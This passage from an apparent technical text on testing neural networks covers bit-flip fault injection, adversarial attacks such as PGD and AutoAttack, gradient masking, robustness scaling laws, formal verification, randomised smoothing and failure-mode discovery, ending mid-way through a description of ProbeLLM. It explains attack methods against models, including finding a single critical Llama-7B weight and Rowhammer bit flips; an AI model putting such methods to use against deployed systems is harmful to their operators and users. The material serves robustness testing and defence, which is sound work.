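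### Flipping bits in the weights

A network can also fail because the hardware changes its weights. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, and a cosmic ray or a worn chip can flip one from 0 to 1. In fault injection, the tester flips a bit on purpose, runs the test set, restores the bit and repeats this with other bits. The tester then reports the share of flips that change the network's answers, or the accuracy lost per flip.

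The damage from a flipped bit depends mostly on its position. In the common 32-bit format, one bit holds the sign, 8 hold the exponent and 23 hold the digits. Flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can outweigh everything else in the calculation. A single flip changes a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number by at most 128 steps, which limits the harm.

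In 2019 Sanghyun Hong and colleagues studied the effect of flipping single bits in the weights of 19 image classifiers. In most of the networks, flipping one particular bit removed more than 90% of the accuracy. In some, 40–50% of the weights contained a bit whose flip removed more than a tenth of the accuracy. If half of the weights have one such bit among their 32, about one random flip in 64 is harmful, and 100 random flips have a 79% chance of including at least one harmful flip.

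In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported that setting a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, destroyed its ability to write coherent text and cut its scores on standard questions to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. The critical weight produces a very large internal value that later layers depend on. Changing weights at random would almost certainly miss it, but Yu and colleagues could find it from a single input by looking for that value.

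Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips, so a tester who injects faults only into stored weights may overestimate the danger. Because error correction in memory does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic, testers also inject faults into the intermediate results passed between layers.

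## Searching for the inputs that make a network fail

In a stress test, the tester chooses the changes beforehand, such as fog or typing errors. An attacker instead looks for whichever change does the most harm. Testers imitate this by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered within a stated limit so that the network gets them wrong. They usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within that limit.

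Robust accuracy can be far below ordinary accuracy. Most research on it uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horses and ships. On RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

### What the attacker knows, may change and wants

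A robust accuracy applies only to one threat model, which defines what the attacker knows, wants and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. Testers mostly assume a white-box attack because that is more cautious.

Limiting the changes to an image requires a way to measure their size. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which testers rescale to between 0 and 1. The most common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one number. Its usual limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The ℓ1 measure adds up the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers have changed.

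Limits on these measures allow very different attacks. Under an ℓ1 limit of 12, an attacker can turn 12 numbers from darkest to brightest, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 obeys the ℓ∞ limit but exceeds the ℓ1 limit, with an ℓ1 size of about 96.

The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). An attacker who wants a car to ignore a stop sign may not care which wrong label the network assigns, but impersonating a particular employee requires that employee's label.

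### Why small changes add up

The simplest case is a classifier with a single layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a positive score means "horse" and a negative one means "ship". An attacker who wants a higher score raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, so all the changes push the score the same way. If the average size of the weights is 0.01, the score can rise by

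8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

An image of a ship with a score of −0.9 can therefore be classified as a horse, although no colour value has moved by more than about 3%. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically move by only about 0.017. So a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size.

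Many units in a deep network only add up weighted inputs and replace negative results with zero, so a small change to the image often has a nearly linear effect, even though the network as a whole is not linear. The gradient can then be used in place of a linear model's weights. For each input number, it gives the rate at which the network's error changes as that number increases.

### Following the gradient

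The gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers take many small steps. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use it on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Add a random change to the photograph, within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which measures the network's error on the correct label.
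3. Move every number by a fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Cut back any number whose total change now exceeds 8/255.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If δ is the current change and α the step, each round calculates

new δ = clip(δ + α × sign(gradient))

where "clip" is the cutting back in step 4. Suppose that α is 2/255, that the random change to one number is +3/255, and that its gradient stays positive. The change grows to +5/255 and +7/255, and then stops at +8/255 because the next step would go over the limit.

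The main defence, adversarial training, uses the same procedure. Developers attack each batch of training images and train the network to classify the altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues use 10 attack steps during training and 40 when they test the trained network. The 10 steps mean that each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

PGD can get stuck and fail on an image that another attack could make the network misclassify. AutoAttack therefore runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different measures of error. The third looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and needs no gradient. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so a developer cannot make a network look better by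 tuning the attack badly. RobustBench ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

### The smallest change that causes an error

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network err, rather than working within a fixed limit. It typically reduces the permitted size after each success and increases it after each failure. Suppose a tester runs one on five photographs and finds smallest changes of 0 (the network was already wrong), 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is then 80% with no change, 60% at a limit of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 12/255. Plotting these figures gives a curve of accuracy against perturbation size.

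This is much like a strength test in which each photograph is a specimen loaded until it fails, and the curve shows how the strengths are scattered. But a tension test pulls in one known direction, whereas an attack has to find the weakest direction among thousands. A steel specimen that has carried 50 ksi can certainly carry 50 ksi, but a photograph that keeps its label under one attack might lose it under a better one. Any distance found by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the smallest distance that changes the label.

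A network with a good curve for one kind of change may also have a poor curve for another. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured curves for 30 defended networks, 20 of them for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network with the best ℓ∞ curve ranked 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. At the usual limits on the size of the change, its robust accuracy was 66.7% under ℓ∞ and 7.8% under ℓ1.

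Even within one measure, the ranking of the networks depends on the limit set on the size of the change. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking as the limit varied. Scionis and colleagues therefore rank networks by the area under the whole curve. This avoids choosing an arbitrary limit, but it also counts changes too large or too small to matter to a particular user.

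An aircraft engineer would ask for the strength that 99% of the material exceeds. The equivalent for a CIFAR-10 network is the largest change that can be made to photographs with the network still classifying 99% of them correctly. For the network at the top of RobustBench, this is zero, because it misclassifies 6.3% of the unaltered photographs.

### When an attack finds nothing

Published robust accuracy overstates the true value by an amount that depends on the attack. Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks, allowing up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. For one network trained on ImageNet, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 20.3% under ℓ2, while the combined attacks lowered it to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞ at the usual limits, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average across 13 networks. The ℓ∞ figures are probably closer to the true values,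 since researchers have worked most on ℓ∞ attacks. But both methods rely heavily on gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial inputs.

Because extra computation can only lower a curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest a short test for new defences. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is below an older network's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new network. This saves effort, but the older network's curve is only an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it too.

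The most serious errors come from defences that hide the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to a multiple of 32 before passing it to the network. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust. An attacker can avoid this problem by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding. If the attacker can change each value by up to 8, about a quarter of the values will cross a rounding boundary in the chosen direction. Each of these jumps by 32, so the average shift is still 8 and the rounding gives very little protection.

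A simple check can expose some of these cases. With a limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square. The network then has to give all of them the same label, which is correct for 10% of CIFAR-10 images. If an attack with this limit leaves the accuracy above 10%, the attack is failing and its results at smaller limits are suspect too.

Researchers have broken many image defences in this way. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recounts that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. In 2020, Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, retested more than 50 defended models and found that robust accuracy was lower than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

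AutoAttack can also be too optimistic, so RobustBench records the best result of any known attack next to AutoAttack's. Some of the gaps on CIFAR-10 are:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to an earlier network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

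MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, which also blocks the gradient, so the stronger attacks used an approximation of the gradient instead. Without MeanSparse, the same two networks have robust accuracies of 73.71% and 71.07%, slightly higher than their scores with MeanSparse under the stronger attacks. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, where robust accuracy with MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the network without it. Attackers also tested Stable Neural ODE with adversarial examples made for the network it was based on, and ran Square Attack on k-Winners-Take-All from 30 random starts. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between zero and 1.35%.

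Defences that use randomness are also difficult to test. In diffusion purification, an image generator adds noise to each input and then cleans it to try to remove the attacker's changes. Early tests used inaccurate gradients and often only one random run per image. According to Talluri, the apparent robustness collapsed when Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough runs. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues retested published defences for language models and found that most also failed against attacks adapted to them.

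Showing that a network's robustness is at least a given amount takes a mathematical proof, because even a strong attack gives only an upper bound. For one small network on RobustBench, the proven lower bound is 32.24%, just below AutoAttack's upper bound of 32.64%.

### Forecasting robust accuracy

Despite these problems, robust accuracy under a fixed attack is fairly predictable. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic photographs. They then fitted a formula for the loss L, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked photographs:

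L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic photographs are.

The formula predicted the loss for two sets of synthetic photographs that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also implied that earlier record-holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With ten times the computation, the best results would come from a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. Following this kind of advice, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that reached 71.59%. The previous record network in their comparison had 267 million weights, took the same computation to train and scored 70.69%. A larger network then reached 73.71%. Like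 the fatigue rule for steel, the formula worked for untested combinations, though only for one family of networks, one dataset and one type of attack.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic synthetic photographs. To find out why, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 altered photographs that had fooled their best network. They were right on about 64% of them on average. If they had also correctly classified every photograph that did not fool the network, their accuracy on the full test would have been 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the altered photographs invalid, for reasons such as no longer showing the original object or clearly showing a different one. Leaving these out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

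The agreement between the two figures of about 90% is suggestive, but both are uncertain. Only three colleagues were tested, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. The forecast extends far beyond the data. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while training the record network took somewhat more than 10²¹. Still, the invalid photographs show that part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself, because changes within the 8/255 limit can alter the right answer.

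The network with 73.71% robust accuracy was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. The record was once 44.04%, held by a network published in 2018. A plateau after 2024 fits the forecast that further gains would be slow and expensive. But *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that the 98 defended networks on this list date from 2018 to 2024, so the record may have lasted partly because nobody has added a newer network.

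A second study reached a different result on how much training data helps. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing image models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The changes to the test images included shifts in colour, overlaid geometric patterns and artistic versions of the same objects. The attack success rate, which is the share of images that a model gets right at first and wrong after the change, fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data.

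Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, however. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both factors, they obtained

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(weights)

For a model with 100 million weights and 10 million training images, the formula gives a success rate of 34.2%. Using a hundred times as many images lowers this to 33.3%, while using ten times as many weights instead lowers it to 21.7%. The benefit of more data almost disappears once model size is taken into account. The formula cannot hold at every scale, since it gives a negative success rate for 100 billion weights and 10 billion images.

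Bartoldson and colleagues found that data and model size mattered about equally. Their earlier experiment is better evidence about cause because they set each one independently, whereas Zimmerli and colleagues compared models that also differed in design and data quality. The two studies also measured different things. Zimmerli and colleagues used no gradient attacks, so their formula describes how models perform under fairly general changes and cannot predict what a determined attacker would achieve.

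### Fragile features or defects of training

Adding up small changes explains how an attack can work, but not why networks have such sensitive directions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these directions carry real information. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if, on average, that number goes up and down with the correct label. It is robust if this stays true after an attacker alters the image within the limit. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including faint patterns that people cannot see and an attacker can easily reverse.

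They tested this with mislabelled images. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network called it a cat, and relabelled it "cat". They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, choosing the target labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, nearly all the labels looked wrong. Yet the new network got 63.3% of unaltered test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats.

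In a harder version, all dogs were assigned the same wrong class, all ships another, and so on. The visible shapes now consistently matched the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than chance on the ordinary test. The new network still got 43.7% right. This explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both learn the same fragile patterns from similar data.

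The explanation has also helped to predict how well privacy attacks work. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a face recognition network. Among defences meant to limit the information a network keeps about its training images, the attacks worked better on networks with higher robust accuracy, and a straight line explained 95% of the variation in their success. When the researchers trained a network to rely on fragile features, the attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. This makes it more likely that the features cause the difference, at least for face recognition.

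Other adversarial examples seem to be plain defects. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran made some that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments. Training on relabelled adversarial examples of the usual kind gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, somewhat below the original results. Training on Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing, so those alterations contained nothing useful about the new label. Random cropping, rotation or recolouring restored the correct label for Nakkiran's kind in about 86% of cases, while the usual kind kept its wrong label about 95% of the time.

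To estimate how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. They counted an adversarial example as a defect of the original network if it hardly changed the average output of the other four. By their loosest threshold, defects made up 64.3% of successful attacks when changes were limited to 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255. Each explanation is right for some attacks, and larger changes mostly exploit fragile features. In an adversarially trained network, however, defects still made up 36.6% at 8/255. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two kinds probably lie on a continuum.

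A tester may keep a collection of adversarial examples to try on the next version of a network. Examples that exploit fragile features will often fool a version retrained on the same data, but those that exploit defects mostly will not. The new version may have just as many defects of its own, so the tester has to run the search again to find them.

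## Proving that no failure lies within a stated range

When an attack fails to change a network's answer, a better attack may still succeed. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the network's output has the property for every input in the set. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, the set might be all images that differ from it by at most 8/255 in any colour value, and the property might be that "ship" gets the highest score. There are too many of these images to check one by one, because each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 settings within the limit, which makes up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images.

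A verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. An exact method will settle any question given enough time, whereas a conservative method is faster but may fail to prove a property that holds. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that verification gives a lower bound on robustness, which attacks cannot provide. If a verifier proves that no change up to 2/255 alters the label and an attack succeeds at 5/255, the smallest change that alters it lies between the two.

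### Bounds worked by hand

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1, when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, to 1, when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Replacing negative values with zero puts h₁ between 0 and 1, and the same reasoning gives the same bounds for h₂. Adding the bounds puts y between 0 and 2, so the verifier cannot prove the requirement.

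In fact y never exceeds 1, because it is the size of the difference between the two inputs. When h₁ is 1, h₂ must be 0. The calculation does not account for this because it tracks only the range of each unit, not how the units are related.

The error grows with depth. Suppose that two more units calculate max(0, 2y − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2y), and the network adds the results. The true sum still lies between 0 and 1. But if the verifier starts from a range of 0 to 2 for y, its upper bounds for the two units are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Another pair of the same kind raises the bound to 8, and with ten pairs in all it reaches 1,024.

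Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bounds. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives zero and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first unit gives zero and y is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds. But each unit that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases.

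Leading verifiers therefore try to tighten the bounds before they split. One way is to bound each unit's output from above with a straight line. If t is between −1 and 1, max(0, t) is never more than (t + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the inputs cancel and y is at most 1, with no splitting. In larger networks, the bounds from these lines are usually somewhat loose, and the verifier splits cases to tighten them.

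### The collision-avoidance networks

The founding case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

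Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice at points between the simulated ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier that splits cases only when it has to. In about 11 hours in total, it proved two properties for 42 of the networks, both forbidding "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is straight ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took 4.6 days and about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases that 300 units could produce. The verifier ran out of time on the other four networks.

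The verifier also found counterexamples. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left", one network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn. For at least one input it advised something else, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulation. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this was later found acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the property that ruled it out.

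### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Its rules set a time limit for each problem and allow a total of six hours for each set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with case splitting. Some of its results were:

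| Problems | Weights per network | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

"Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples. The winner solved many of the ACAS Xu problems in about two seconds each, using a graphics processor.

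The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they contain more complicated operations, and the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a simple method could settle. Among the benchmarks with a published description, the network most like a language model is a classifier with about 4,000 weights. Its input is 30 numbers that another, unverified network produces from a sentence, so the proof covers ranges of those numbers but does not cover how the other network turns a new sentence into them.

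Networks trained to be provably robust are also less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe such networks for CIFAR-10. At a limit of 8/255, the better of two classified 57.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the verifier proved that 35.5% would keep their correct label under any change within that limit. The top network on RobustBench reaches 93.7% on unaltered photographs and 73.7% under attack. A better attack could lower the 73.7% but, if the proofs are correct, not the 35.5%.

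A verifier can run out of time before it determines whether a photograph is safe. At 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph, the verifier proved 66.0% of photographs safe for one network and ran out of time on 6.6%. For a wider network, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

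Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had none. But the organisers can catch a false proof only if someone has a valid counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

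Rounding is a further difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the computer that runs the network rounds every result. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore get different labels on different machines. The organisers run each counterexample on one fixed version of the software, which makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

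### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. The tester makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. The network labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, which is a new classifier, and not to the original network.

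Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns a probability into a position on a standard bell curve. For probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives 2.326 and −2.326, a difference of 4.652. With noise of 0.5, the radius is half the noise times this difference, 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

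The proof assumes the worst network that could have produced these probabilities. An attacker's change shifts all the noisy copies, and the label loses the largest share of them if the network separates the two labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case, a change of size 1 reduces the label's share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. A change of size 1.16 reduces it to 50%.

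The guarantee is itself statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The tester has to estimate it from a sample, using the same arithmetic as for steel specimens. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, and so that the radius is at least 1.16. Raising the confidence in those bounds to 99.9% takes 688 copies. Larger samples extend the radius only slowly. If 100,000 copies all got the same label, the tester could be 95% confident of a radius of only about 2.0.

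On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The larger radii needed more noise, which reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 44%. All these radii cover only small changes, since moving every colour value of a standard ImageNet photograph by one step out of 255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5.

### Whether the statement proved is the one that matters

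Supporters of verification argue that only a proof covers every case in the set, because however many inputs a tester tries, a failure could lie between them. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, accept that testing needs less computation and can handle larger networks, but point out that it does not provide a provable guarantee.

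Critics answer that the most important requirements have no formal definition. A driving system has to recognise that there is a pedestrian ahead, and a pedestrian is as hard to define in pixels as the National Academies committee's example of a car. A verifier can instead prove that small changes to a particular photograph of a pedestrian leave the label unchanged. A person has to supply the photograph and its correct label, and the proof doesn't cover photographs of other pedestrians. Proofs for 10,000 test photographs cover only a sample, so any conclusion about new photographs is statistical, like an ordinary error rate.

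To get around this problem, the designers of one of the competition's benchmarks trained a second network to generate the image a car's camera would record with another vehicle at a given distance. The verifier treats the two networks as one, whose inputs are the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. "A vehicle at this distance" then formally means any image that the second network generates for that distance. But a real camera may produce images that this network never generates, and the proof does not cover those.

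The critics' other objection is that a proof about a model of the world can fail wherever the model is wrong. This applies even to ACAS Xu, where every input is a physical quantity. The proofs concern the networks' advice. To prove that aircraft following that advice will not collide, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move and how far the sensors can err.

Supporters reply that engineers already work this way. Bridge designers use approximate equations and measured strengths, and nobody rejects their calculations because the model of the steel is imperfect. This is a good reply for a system like ACAS Xu, since engineers can measure speeds and sensor errors and allow a margin for them. It is much weaker for cameras, because there is no standard measurement of how far the images a network generates differ from real streets, so engineers have no basis for choosing a margin.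 Critics could also point out that a bridge calculation gives an estimate, and that a proof based on measurements is no more certain than they are.

How accurate a proof's model of the system has to be also depends on whether an attacker is looking for errors in it. Programmers normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. A proof about a network assumes that its weights stay fixed, so an attacker who can flip bits in them can cause a failure that the proof ruled out. Some supporters of such proofs conclude that engineers should extend them to the physics of the chip, which would require a formal model of how memory cells disturb one another.

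## Sorting observed failures into modes

After a search, a stress test or a month of use, a tester may have thousands of failed cases, too many to study and retest one by one. The tester needs a short list of failure modes, each described clearly enough for someone else to collect new cases and measure how often the network fails on them. A taxonomy drawn up in advance contains only the kinds of failure its makers thought of, so researchers have looked for ways to get the categories from the failures themselves. However, a computer can sort almost any set of failures into plausible groups, even when the failures have nothing in common.

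### Slice discovery

A slice is a group of inputs that share something a person could name, such as stop signs in snow. In *Domino* (2022), a network underperforms on a slice if its average score there is lower than on all other inputs by more than a margin the tester chooses. Slice discovery is the automated search for such groups when nobody has labelled the inputs. It has four steps:

1. A second network embeds each case, which means that it turns the case into a list of numbers. Similar cases get similar lists.
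2. A clustering program groups cases whose lists are close together. Many programs also take the errors into account, so that they find groups with high failure rates.
3. A person or a language model looks at each group and describes what its cases share.
4. The tester collects fresh cases that fit the description and measures the failure rate.

Suppose a network misses 10% of stop signs, and one group of its failures contains many signs in snow. The tester photographs 200 more stop signs in snow. If the network misses 60 of them, the mode has a failure rate of 30%. If it misses 20, the rate is still 10%, so snow makes no difference.

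The groups depend on what the embedding represents. If it represents only the content of the images, a group may contain errors with several causes. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) group cases whose predictions depend on the same training examples, because they want all the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason".

### Groups that fail by chance

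Suppose that a network fails on 10% of cases of every kind, so there is no mode to find. A tester forms 1,000 random groups of 50 cases. The average group contains 5 failures, and the probability that a group contains 10 or more is

P = Σ C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k), for k from 10 to 50

which is 0.0245. About 25 of the 1,000 groups will therefore show a failure rate of 20% or more, and someone who studies only those 25 will probably find something that the cases in each have in common.

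The tester can detect most of these false modes by collecting new cases. With 100 new cases for each of the 25 descriptions, the chance that any of them reaches a 20% failure rate again is about 5%. A real mode with a failure rate of 30% would pass the same test 99% of the time. Without new cases, the tester would have to require at least 16 failures in a group of 50, or 32%, to keep the chance of even one false mode among the 1,000 groups below 5%.

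That threshold applies only to groups formed without looking at the errors. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of trains in snow and the network misses the train in 20 of them, the same 10% as elsewhere. A program that looks for errors can group those 20 photographs together. They all show snow and are all failures, but the network is no worse in snow than elsewhere.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw the wrong conclusion from such groups. They trained a network to find objects in everyday photographs and ran two slice discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results for five objects. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 photographs from each of 12 groups and described where the network did badly. The researchers then looked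 for up to 40 photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The matching photographs came from the collection that the programs had searched, so some may have been in the original groups, which would make the descriptions look better than they were.

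Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more reliable. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of their group's 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two programs' groups. Johnson and colleagues note that most earlier studies judged slices by how well a description fitted, without checking the description on other images.

Another approach is to write the descriptions first. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle at night. Another model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the condition. If the condition matters, the error rate should rise with the score. It did for dumpsters that look like trucks. It showed no consistent trend for very distant cars, and there were too few cars hidden by trees to tell.

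Of the 102 slices this method produced, 74% matched one that experts had defined. *HiBug2* (2025), which combines tags such as an object's colour and pose, produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched. These results probably overstate how well both methods would do in real use, because the researchers had removed every error that didn't belong to one of the experts' slices, and those are the errors that make up false modes.

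### How ProbeLLM finds modes and their limits

The methods so far sort failures that a tester already has. ProbeLLM, which Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROBELLM*, also searches for new failures in language models. It starts from questions in standard benchmarks:

1. A language model, the generator, writes a new question based on an earlier one. It either moves to a topic the search has not covered (a macro step) or changes details within the same topic (a micro step).
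2. The generator works out the correct answer, with web search and Python code to help. The model under test answers the question, and another model compares the two answers.
3. The program chooses which question to build on next, and repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. For each failure, a language model describes the error in words. An embedding model turns the question and this description together into a list of numbers.
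5. A clustering program finds dense groups and sets the remaining failures aside as noise.
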